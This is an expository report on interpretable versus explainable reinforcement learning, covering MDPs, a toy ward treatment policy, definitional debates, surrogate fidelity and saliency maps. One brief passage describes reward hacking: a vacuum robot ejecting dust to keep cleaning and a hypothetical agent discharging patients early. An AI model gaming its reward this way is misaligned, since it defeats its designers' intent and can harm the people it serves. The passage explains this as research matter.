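# Interpretable reinforcement learning: what it means and how it differs from explainable reinforcement learning

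## What a sequential decision-making agent is and what there is to understand about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and video games, move robots and control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Many of these agents are neural networks, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from the numbers inside one. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator who cannot understand such an agent should put it in charge of a fusion reactor.

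Interpretable reinforcement learning is the attempt to build agents whose workings a person can follow. Many researchers use "explainable reinforcement learning" to mean explaining an opaque agent's choices after training, without changing the agent, though others use the two terms interchangeably. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces the recent interest to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme first focused on systems that learn from labelled examples and later expanded to include reinforcement learning.

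### The parts of the problem

At each time step $t$ the agent meets a state $s_t$, which describes the situation it is in. It picks an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and lands in a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple

$$(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s, a)$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state description. The agent usually starts out knowing neither $P$ nor $R$ and has to learn from what happens when it acts.

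A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

that is, all future rewards added up, each one shrunk by a further factor of $\gamma$ for every step it lies ahead, and averaged over the chance in the environment and in the policy. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. It also favours speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as Murphy calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent cares about the immediate reward and nothing else. The designer picks this number, and anyone who later puzzles over a short-sighted agent would do well to check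 it first.

Two further quantities come up constantly. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that had the Q-values of the best policy would need nothing more, since it could take the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, estimates them from experience with the update

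$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves.

The agent often cannot see the full state. Researchers then model the problem as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation that depends, perhaps noisily, on a hidden state. In Murphy's example of a maze, the same view of a door could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different move. The agent therefore has to keep information from earlier steps, either as the raw history, a learned memory, or a "belief state", which is a probability for every possible hidden state, updated with each new observation. In principle the belief state contains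 all the information the best policy needs, but computing that policy exactly is infeasible for most problems. Memory also makes the agent harder for a person watching to understand, because it can respond differently to two identical observations for a reason that appears in neither.

An agent with a handful of states can keep its Q-values in a table, but Milani and colleagues point out that this is not possible with large or continuous state spaces. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network takes the state as input (sensor readings, say, or the pixels of a screen) and returns either a Q-value for each action or the probability of choosing each action. The Deep Q-Network of 2015 returns Q-values, while other designs learn a policy and a value function together, as Saulières (2025) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Training adjusts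 the network's weights, whereas tabular Q-learning overwrites a cell that concerns one state and one action. Because a single weight may affect the decision in every state, a reader learns almost nothing by looking at it alone.

### One policy written three ways

Take an invented hospital ward, with thresholds that are no guide to treatment. The state of a patient consists of two numbers: blood pressure, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Every four hours the agent chooses one of three treatments: intravenous fluids, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next four hours, or waiting. It receives a reward of 1 when the patient leaves the ward alive and 0 at all other times. Here is a policy as a table:

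| | Lactate 2 or below | Lactate above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 65 | vasopressor | vasopressor |
| Pressure 65 or above | wait | fluids |

The same policy can be written as a decision tree with two tests. If the pressure is below 65, the agent gives the vasopressor. If not, it gives fluids when the lactate is above 2 and otherwise waits.

And here it is as a small neural network, with two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that switch on or off:

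- $h_1 = 1$ if $-0.31 \times \text{pressure} + 20.15 > 0$, otherwise 0
- $h_2 = 1$ if $0.74 \times \text{lactate} - 1.48 > 0$, otherwise 0
- score for vasopressor: $0.4 + 1.1\,h_1 + 0.6\,h_2$
- score for fluids: $0.4 - 0.9\,h_1 + 1.6\,h_2$
- score for waiting: $0.9 - 0.9\,h_1 + 0.6\,h_2$

The agent chooses the treatment with the highest score. For a patient with pressure 80 and lactate 3, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1. The scores are then 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, so the patient gets fluids, as in the tree. The network and the tree agree for every patient, but the thresholds 65 and 2 are not among the network's thirteen numbers. To recover the 65, a reader has to think of dividing 20.15 by 0.31. Trained networks can have millions of weights, and usually no such simple division reveals a threshold.

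Whether a person can read a policy depends on its size as well as its form. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) notes that a very deep tree can be too hard for a person to read, while a network with a few hidden nodes may be readable. Tables become unreadable fastest as problems grow, because a table covering ten measurements, each divided into ten bands, needs ten billion cells. Readability also depends on how the policy is written as code. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) shows a policy for a toy driving task first as a call to a stored file, which is opaque, and then "unfolded" into three lines of arithmetic and a comparison.

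### What sequence adds

Like an agent, a classifier maps an input to an output, such as an X-ray to a label of pneumonia or no pneumonia. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that explaining an agent's action at a single moment looks the same as explaining a classifier's answer, because in both cases a black box takes in some features and returns one output. Methods that identify the features behind a classifier's answer therefore carry over to an agent's action, but they don't account for what happens before or after that moment.

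For the patient with pressure 80 and lactate 3, fluids and waiting both bring an immediate reward of 0. Suppose that fluids lead with probability 0.8 to a state worth 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0.4, and that after waiting the two states are equally likely. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the Q-value of fluids is $0.95 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4) = 0.76$, and that of waiting is about 0.62. The advantage of fluids comes entirely from states the patient has not reached yet. The tree doesn't include these rewards, probabilities or state values, so someone who has read it can predict every choice the agent will make without knowing why fluids are better than waiting.

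The agent's actions also determine what it sees next. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, give this as their main reason for treating reinforcement learning separately. They argue that a classifier handles each case on its own, whereas an agent reached its present state through its earlier actions. An action may therefore be explained by something that happened much earlier or by something the agent has yet to reach. Gajcin and Dusparic use a small grid world as an illustration, in which an agent has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. The contents of the agent's current square would explain very little about why it moved right, and a good answer would be that it picked up the blue key some steps earlier or that the blue lock is in that direction.

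A reinforcement learning agent also isn't given the correct action for each state, whereas the designer of the X-ray classifier can check each output against a label. The agent has only the reward, which may arrive dozens of actions later, and it has to learn which of those actions led to it. A strange move might therefore be a mistake or a discovery. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators and turned the game in its favour. According to Dazeley and colleagues, David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reportedly could not explain the move until he had examined the program's calculations.

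Some evidence suggests that people think about agents in terms of sequence without being prompted. In experiments reported in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), participants explained an agent's behaviour in their own words, and they mentioned its future actions third most often, after its actions and features. One participant wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021) describes a comparison in text-based games, where most participants found the agent's goals easier to grasp from one condensed account of a whole run than from an explanation of every step. Those participants rated their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than a test of it.

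### Five things to understand

"Why did the agent do that?" can be a question about one action, such as giving a patient fluids at noon, but a full answer may need more than the patient's readings. Beechey and colleagues distinguish the agent's behaviour (it gave fluids), the outcomes of that behaviour (the return that actually follows, on average) and the agent's predictions (the return it estimates). If an agent estimates a return of 0.9 where the true figure is 0.76, explaining the estimate does not explain what will happen to the patient. Beechey and colleagues find that earlier work in their line of research often left unclear which of the three it was explaining.

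A recurring behaviour is harder to see. Suppose a patient's pressure drops to 60 while lactate stays normal. The agent gives the vasopressor and the pressure climbs to 75. Four hours later the pressure is 75, which is above 65, so the agent waits. The drug wears off, the pressure falls back to 60, and the cycle repeats. Each decision follows from a simple two-test tree, but the tree doesn't show the cycle, which arises from the policy and the patient's physiology together. Few works explain behaviour at this level. Saulières counts 176 works on explaining policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions, and suspects that the field inherited the imbalance from research on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain.

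Understanding the whole policy differs from following one decision because it requires knowing what the agent would do in every state, including states no patient has been in yet. As Kohler and colleagues stress, a person working out one action from a tree follows a single path and doesn't look at the other branches, so a large tree can be easy to apply but exhausting to read in full.

An agent may pursue a different goal from the one its designer intended, because it maximises the reward the designer wrote down, which may not capture that intention. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. Researchers call this reward hacking. On the ward, an agent rewarded when patients leave alive could discharge them too early if it also controlled discharge. When an agent has to balance several objectives, people can make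 sense of its behaviour only if they know how much weight it gives each one. For example, it may take a short cut across ice because it puts speed ahead of safety.

Finally, there is how training led to the agent's choices. An agent may avoid fluids in some state because fluids do harm there, or because it tried them three times and the outcomes happened to be bad. The finished policy looks the same either way. Milani and colleagues describe methods that look for the individual experiences whose removal would most change the estimated Q-values. A person can use these methods to judge whether the agent had enough data to support a choice and what kind of data it lacked.

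### Who is asking

Which of these matters most depends on the person. A designer wants to find and fix faults before release, which means checking that the agent relies on sensible features rather than accidental correlations, that small malicious changes to its input do not disrupt its decisions, and that the reward produces the intended behaviour. Designers can handle technical detail and are normally the only people with access to the training process.

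Some users are experts in the field where the agent is used, and others are not. The doctor knows medicine but may know nothing about machine learning, and she has only a few minutes to decide whether to follow the recommendation for this patient. The patient has no expertise in either field and is more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair or what would have led to a different one. Gajcin and Dusparic interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people in the patient's position a legal right to an explanation, though lawyers dispute how far that right goes.

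A regulator has to decide whether to allow the system at all and, after an accident, who is responsible. Glanois and colleagues say, for example, that the law should allow a self-driving car on the road only once someone has shown with high confidence that it is safe. Explanations of single actions cannot show this, because the car must also be safe in situations that have not come up yet. The regulator needs something closer to the whole policy, in a form that an outsider can inspect.

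So far, researchers have mostly served the designer, who is often a researcher too. Gajcin and Dusparic find that most methods produce low-level, technical output for developers and experts. Of the 238 papers in the field that Saulières examined, only 55 included a user study of their method.

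## Whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean different things

Suppose two hospitals have the small neural network from the ward example and the two-test tree that agrees with it. One hospital uses the tree to choose treatments, while the other uses the network and shows the tree beside each recommendation so that the doctor can see a reason. Most researchers would agree that these arrangements are different, but they disagree about what to call them, and some use one word for both.

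### How researchers use the two words

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, urges the field to learn from what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another. According to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, he accepts "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) gives his definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. A doctor could understand the cause from a readable policy or from a good account of an unreadable one, so both hospitals could meet this definition.

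Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, quote a broad definition of interpretability by the machine learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". After looking up both words in a dictionary, Puiutta and Veith conclude that an interpretation contains an explanation and also puts it into terms the listener can grasp, so they propose using only "interpretability" for the field. They call a method interpretable if it produces explanations of an agent's decisions and presents them so that a lay person can predict what the agent will do. They call a model "intrinsically" interpretable if its designers kept it simple enough to understand, and they call interpretability "post-hoc" if it comes from a second, simpler model built after training.

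Lipton (2016) had already drawn much the same distinction in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else one can learn from the model. Other writers make interpretability a part of explainability instead. Gilpin and colleagues do so, according to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) do something similar in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, where they gloss interpretability as "intrinsic explainability". In the same paper, they announced InterpPol, a workshop on interpretable policies, and named the lack of definitions as the field's biggest challenge.

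Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the two words for competing practices. Interpretable machine learning means building a model in a form that people can follow, while explainable machine learning means building a black box and then a second model to explain it. Rudin wants people to stop doing the latter where the stakes are high. Glanois and colleagues apply a milder version of this contrast to reinforcement learning. They treat interpretability as a passive quality of a model, and explainability as active because someone applies an outside procedure, usually after training, to gain insight into the model's decisions. They use "intelligibility" as the general word for both.

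Sources define "interpretable" and "explainable" differently, so a reader can't rely on the labels alone. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme by Roscher and colleagues in which interpretability concerns the model together with its data, and explainability also includes the person who has to understand. The paper itself defines explainability as a technical understanding of how inputs lead to outputs, such that a person could generate the output. This is very close to what Lipton calls simulatability, the strictest form of *interpretability* in his scheme. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, argues from experimental psychology that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements.

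Erasmus and colleagues, who approach the question through the philosophy of science, distinguish the terms differently. They argue that neural networks are already explainable. For a network that grades breast tissue in mammograms, the grade can be deduced from the network's weights, the numbers that describe the image, and the rule for choosing the most probable class. On one classic account, a scientific explanation only has to be a sound deduction from at least one law. Extra weights make the deduction longer and harder for people to understand, but it is still a deduction. On Erasmus and colleagues' account, to interpret an explanation is to turn it into another that people understand better. So on the ward, the network's thirteen numbers explain why the patient got fluids, and the tree is an interpretation of that explanation.

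Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to achieve explainability, which would be odd if every network were already explainable. People who try to make a network interpretable also don't usually start with an explanation they want to improve, because they want to understand the network itself. This seems to describe the field accurately. Beisbart and Räz conclude that it is more natural to treat the two words as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding.

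Krishnan, another philosopher, doubts that searching for definitions is worthwhile. According to Beisbart and Räz, she argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as detecting discrimination or justifying a model's use, and that they can state and pursue those goals without using the word. Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be useful in the way money is, as a means to many ends. The ward example gives some support to both sides. A regulator who worries only that the agent might withhold vasopressors from patients in shock could demand a proof that it won't, which might not require a readable policy. But a readable policy would also let the regulator notice faults that nobody had thought to check for.

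### What makes a model transparent

Lipton looks for transparency at the level of the whole model, of its parts, and of the algorithm that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human limits keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes a decision tree's size from the work needed for one decision. A full tree twenty tests deep has more than a million end points, but each decision takes only twenty tests.

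A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. Lipton's example is a tree node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, however simple the rest of it is. Lipton also warns that a parameter's apparent meaning can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

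The ward network is simulatable, since a person can do its sums by hand, but it is a poor example of decomposability. Its choice depends only on the differences between scores, so a single weight read on its own can suggest the opposite of what the network does. High lactate, for example, adds 0.6 to the score for waiting but 1.6 to the score for fluids, so in patients with normal pressure it makes the network stop waiting.

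*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks simulatability highest, on the grounds that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The ward network counts against this ranking because it can be simulatable without being fully decomposable. The million-leaf tree can also be decomposable even though no one could survey all of it, so Lipton's notions are better treated as separate questions.

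His third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning has no such guarantee. The usage has drifted here too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still calls interpretability "ill-defined", credits Lipton with the three notions but defines algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output, which concerns the finished model rather than its training. Even with algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, someone could understand a training algorithm completely and be unable to read the ten-billion-cell table it filled in. Glanois and colleagues therefore give the notion less weight, since they care mainly about the policy that training produces.

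### Why an agent needs more than one verdict

Lipton wrote about classifiers and similar models and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent has more parts, which Glanois and colleagues group into the inputs (observations and any other information it receives), the models (how the environment changes, and which outcomes are preferable), and the decision-making (the policy or the value functions). The preference model is often just the reward, but a designer might also write it as a logic program.

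Glanois and colleagues apply Lipton's notions to each component of an agent rather than to the agent as a whole. They think practical problems seldom allow a whole agent to be simulatable, because it would need simple inputs, a simple preference model, a simple decision procedure and possibly a simple transition model all at once. They also think a single verdict on the whole agent teaches little, since its components can differ. They describe one approach as having simulatable reward and decision-making models but inputs that nobody can interpret. Another combines simple inputs and a simulatable reward with transition and decision-making models that are only decomposable.

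The ward agent has readable inputs, a reward that fits in one sentence and a policy with two tests. It has no readable model of how a patient's body responds to treatment, so the tree alone could not show that fluids were better than waiting. If pressure and lactate were replaced with two numbers that a neural network extracts from a bedside video, the policy might begin "if the first number is below 0.3, give the vasopressor". Any nurse could follow this rule, even though nobody could say what it meant. Labelling the whole agent "interpretable" would hide this problem, but assessing each component separately shows that it lies in the inputs.

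In the workshop paper, Kohler and colleagues likewise insist that a readable policy needs a meaningful state description, such as objects instead of pixels in video games. They leave open whether every decision problem that a person can read has a solution that a person can read. If some do not, clear inputs and rewards would not guarantee a clear policy.

### One tree in two jobs

The example of the two hospitals is the clearest test of whether the distinction is real. To make the test harder, suppose the network is now too large for anyone to recover the threshold of 65 by division. An engineer records the network's decisions for several thousand patients and fits a tree to them. The tree fits well but not perfectly, with tests at 66 and 2 instead of 65 and 2.

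If the hospital replaces the network with this tree to choose treatments, the tree is an interpretable policy, and the engineer has done distillation, which means training a simpler policy to copy a trained network. If the hospital keeps using the network, the same tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates an opaque one to explain it.

But the standard of success changes when the tree is used as the policy rather than as an explanation of the network. For a patient with pressure 65.5 and lactate 1.5, the network waits, while the tree prescribes a vasopressor. The tree is therefore wrong about this patient if it is meant to explain the network. If the tree is the policy, there is no other decision-maker for it to describe, so it is judged by whether patients who get the drug at 65.5 are more or less likely to leave the ward alive. They might do as well as they would under the network,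 or better.

So people judge a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the agent it explains, and a policy by its return. A surrogate with high fidelity can still have a low return. Suppose that pressure is below 65 in only 2 of every 100 decisions. A tree with one test, which gives fluids when lactate is above 2 and otherwise waits, then agrees with the original network 98% of the time but never gives a vasopressor. If a hospital relied on that 98% and used the tree to choose treatments, it would deny the drug to every patient in shock.

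Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes sorting kinds of interpretability by which part of a machine learning system people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. Under this scheme, when the tree acts, it is both the part being explained and the part used to explain it. When the network acts, people use the tree to explain the network, and the explanation can be wrong wherever the two differ.

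When a tree was made does not settle how to classify it. Puiutta and Veith define post-hoc interpretability as building a second, simpler model after training, and their table of methods lists several distilled policies as post-hoc. But they list Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning as "intrinsic", although it also trains a neural network first and then searches for a short program that stays close to it. The exception makes sense because the program itself acts, as it did when it drove the car in the method's racing simulator tests.

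### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's best-known claim is that explanations "must be wrong". By an explanation she means a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation used alongside one must differ from it somewhere. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and that someone looking at one case cannot tell whether it belongs to that tenth. If they can't trust the explanation, they can't use it as grounds for trusting the black box.

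Logically, this argument means that either a readable model matches the black box everywhere or every readable model gets some cases wrong. The original ward tree matches its network perfectly, so Rudin would advise using the tree to choose actions and discarding the network. Her argument matters more when nobody can find such a tree, as is normal with large networks. It doesn't show how many cases a surrogate gets wrong or whether those cases matter. It also doesn't cover explanations that never try to imitate the whole model. "The network gave fluids because lactate was above 2" can be true of one patient and leave out almost everything else. Rudin criticizes such partial explanations on different grounds. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, can look almost the same whether it is meant to explain the answer "husky" or the answer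 "flute".

Rudin also argues that a surrogate can agree almost perfectly with the original model while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a tool that doesn't use it. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and keep "explanation" for accounts of what a model computes.

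The same thing could happen on the ward. Low blood pressure tends to reduce urine output. If the engineer's records include urine output, her fitting procedure might use it instead of pressure and produce the rule "give a vasopressor when urine output is low". That surrogate could agree with the network on nearly every recorded patient. But if a patient had normal pressure and low urine output because of a blocked catheter, the surrogate would predict a vasopressor and the network would not give one. Even before such a patient arrived, the doctors would wrongly believe that the network uses urine output, which was never among its inputs.

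*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reaches a similar but more conditional conclusion, that most available methods will at best be reliable near one case but misleading about the model as a whole. It takes experiments to determine whether real people draw false conclusions from real explanations.

Rudin's recommendation also assumes that a readable model performs well enough for the task. She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped her team correct the data. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is good evidence about prediction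 from tabular data, but none of it concerns an agent whose actions change what it observes next. Any performance lost by using a readable policy in that setting has to be measured separately.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues, by contrast, that scientists can gain justified knowledge by interpreting an opaque model after training, provided that they check the results against evidence. A scientist who takes a hypothesis from a surrogate can test it in the laboratory before anyone relies on it, but a doctor treating a patient usually can't. Oh's defence and Rudin's warning may therefore both be right about the settings they address.

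### A hundred decisions in a row

Rudin wrote about models that make one prediction per case, but she also showed how small errors build up. A COMPAS survey has more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of the surveys will contain at least one mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to a surrogate that follows an agent through time. Say that it agrees with the network on 99% of decisions and that its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it agrees on every decision in a run of 100 is

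$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

With one decision every four hours, 100 decisions cover just under seventeen days on the ward. At Rudin's 90% agreement, the surrogate has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of matching all 100. For a 95% chance, it would need to agree on about 99.95% of individual decisions.

The 37% figure assumes that disagreements are independent, which is a strong assumption. With the tree's threshold at 66, a patient whose pressure stays at 65.5 for a week produces a disagreement at every decision, while a patient whose pressure is never between 65 and 66 produces none. At 99% agreement, a 100-step run contains one disagreement on average. The surrogate would match no runs if each contained exactly one disagreement, and 99% of runs if the disagreements filled the other 1%. The true figure can therefore lie anywhere between these extremes, and finding it requires comparing whole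 runs.

A doctor who asks only about the noon decision can rely on the 99% figure. But a doctor who wants to know how the agent will treat a patient over the next two weeks needs the figure for the whole run, because an explanation that is nearly always right about single steps may still predict the full course of treatment poorly.

The effect of the tree's error at 65.5 also depends on whether the tree or the network chooses the treatment. If the network chooses, it waits, and the tree's error doesn't affect the patient. If the tree chooses, the patient gets the vasopressor and his pressure rises. The tree must then make its next decision for a patient in a different state from the one the network would have faced, perhaps a state absent from the engineer's records. The hospital can learn little about this case by counting how often the tree and the network agree, so it has to find out how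 patients fare when the tree chooses their treatment.

### Unreadable trees and readable networks

One objection to the distinction is that some trees are too large to read while some networks are readable, so "interpretable" and "explainable" cannot simply refer to trees and networks. Kohler and colleagues observe in the workshop paper that trees which imitate neural policies often have to grow very deep. A hospital that let such a tree choose actions would have a policy that nobody could read and no explanation of it. It might then fit a smaller tree to explain the large one, which Puiutta and Veith allow for when they say that post-hoc methods also work on intrinsically interpretable models.

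The objection holds against anyone who calls a policy interpretable because of its type, but it does much less to weaken the contrast between the two jobs. An interpretable policy must meet two separate requirements, that the model acts and that a person can read it. The thirteen-number ward network meets both, at least for an engineer who has a few minutes to read it.

Another difficulty is that readability depends on the reader, including how much time the engineer has. Glanois and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) likewise ties opacity to a system's audience, purpose and field of use. Which explanation is useful also depends on what the listener already knows. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows where he lives needs to be told what the incinerator's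 particles do to lungs, while someone who already knows about the particles needs to be told where he lives.

This weakens the case for readable policies as a complete answer, though it doesn't change which model chose the treatment, how often the surrogate agrees with the network, or how many patients survive. A patient who has never heard of lactate learns nothing from a two-test tree until the doctor puts it into other words, and the doctor's version may simplify or mislead. With a readable policy, though, the doctor can still check her words against the policy that made the decision.

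A harder objection concerns doctors themselves. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) notes that people explain their actions without being transparent or decomposable, and that even those who doubt such explanations keep asking for them in daily life. Lipton agrees that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in the post-hoc sense, since they may decide by one process and explain by another. If a hospital accepts post-hoc explanations from its staff, it is hard to see why it should reject them from a network on principle.

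Lipton also uses this comparison as a warning. In college admissions, he says, talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience could create the same problem in software. He describes a game-playing agent by Krening and colleagues in which a separate model, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, puts the agent's strategy into words. Those sentences may be plausible without accurately explaining the agent's decisions. A hospital can at least question a doctor further, look at her record and hold her responsible, so it doesn't have to rely on her explanations alone.

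### Which disagreements are about words

Much of the dispute disappears once the authors' vocabularies are applied to the two hospitals. Their definitions imply roughly these labels:

| | The tree chooses the treatment | The network chooses, and the tree accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | interpretable through transparency | interpretable post-hoc |
| Puiutta and Veith | intrinsically interpretable | interpretable post-hoc |
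| Rudin | interpretable | a black box with a summary of its predictions |
| Glanois and colleagues | interpretable | explainable |
| Kohler and colleagues (workshop paper) | interpretable, or intrinsically explainable | explainable post-hoc |
| Erasmus and colleagues | explainable in terms that need little interpretation | explainable even without the tree, which interprets the explanation |

The columns differ in every row of the table. Whether post-hoc explanation is a kind of interpretability, or interpretability a kind of explainability, is therefore a question about how to use words, which no experiment could settle. Beisbart and Räz likewise remark that the words are ultimately not what matters.

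Other disagreements would remain even if everyone defined the terms the same way. Rudin thinks a surrogate with imperfect fidelity is an unsafe basis for high-stakes decisions, while people who build surrogates for such decisions evidently think it can be good enough. Whether it is depends on where the errors fall and how serious they are. Researchers also disagree about whether readable policies can match networks on hard sequential tasks, which they can test by training both. A more philosophical question is how much of an agent's mechanism a person must grasp. Glanois and colleagues side with those who think even post-hoc accounts require some understanding of the model itself, because a person who understands a decision should be able to say what would have happened if the input had been different. They say explainability seems at first to offer only a functional understanding, of what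 a model's outputs are for. Krishnan questions whether people should aim to understand the agent or pursue safety and fairness directly.

In this report, an interpretable policy is one that chooses the actions itself and that a person can understand by reading it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an agent's choices that a separate procedure produces after training, and explainable reinforcement learning is the study of such explanations. "Intelligible" describes anything a person can understand in either way. A distilled tree is an interpretable policy if it chooses the actions and is small enough to read, but a surrogate if it only describes a network that chooses them. Readability depends on the reader, who is the system designer here unless otherwise stated, as in most of the survey by Glanois and colleagues.

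## Explanations made after training and whether people learn from them

A hospital that lets an unreadable network make decisions can explain them in several ways besides fitting a surrogate tree. Saulières sorts these methods by whether they explain one action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. Milani and colleagues sort them by whether they draw on the features of the state, the training process and the MDP, or the agent's long-term behaviour. Under both schemes, saliency maps explain single decisions, while summaries of an agent's behaviour explain the policy.

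### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, which are also used on image classifiers, mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. Early versions used the network's gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found these maps hard to read, partly because the gradient can point towards changes that make no physical sense. They instead blurred one small patch of the screen and measured how much the output changed.

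For a video-game frame $I_t$ and a pixel at position $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M(i,j)$ is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that peak at pixel $(i,j)$ and fade with distance, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurry near $(i,j)$ and sharp elsewhere. Blurring hides the patch without adding new edges and colours, as a plain grey square would. If the patch contains the ball in Pong, the blur gives the network less precise information about where the ball is.

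The network then processes the original frames and the same frames with only the latest one altered. The saliency of the patch is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence that ends in the altered frame. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction and colour the screen accordingly. Their agents also estimate the value of each situation, so they make a second map from the changes in that estimate.

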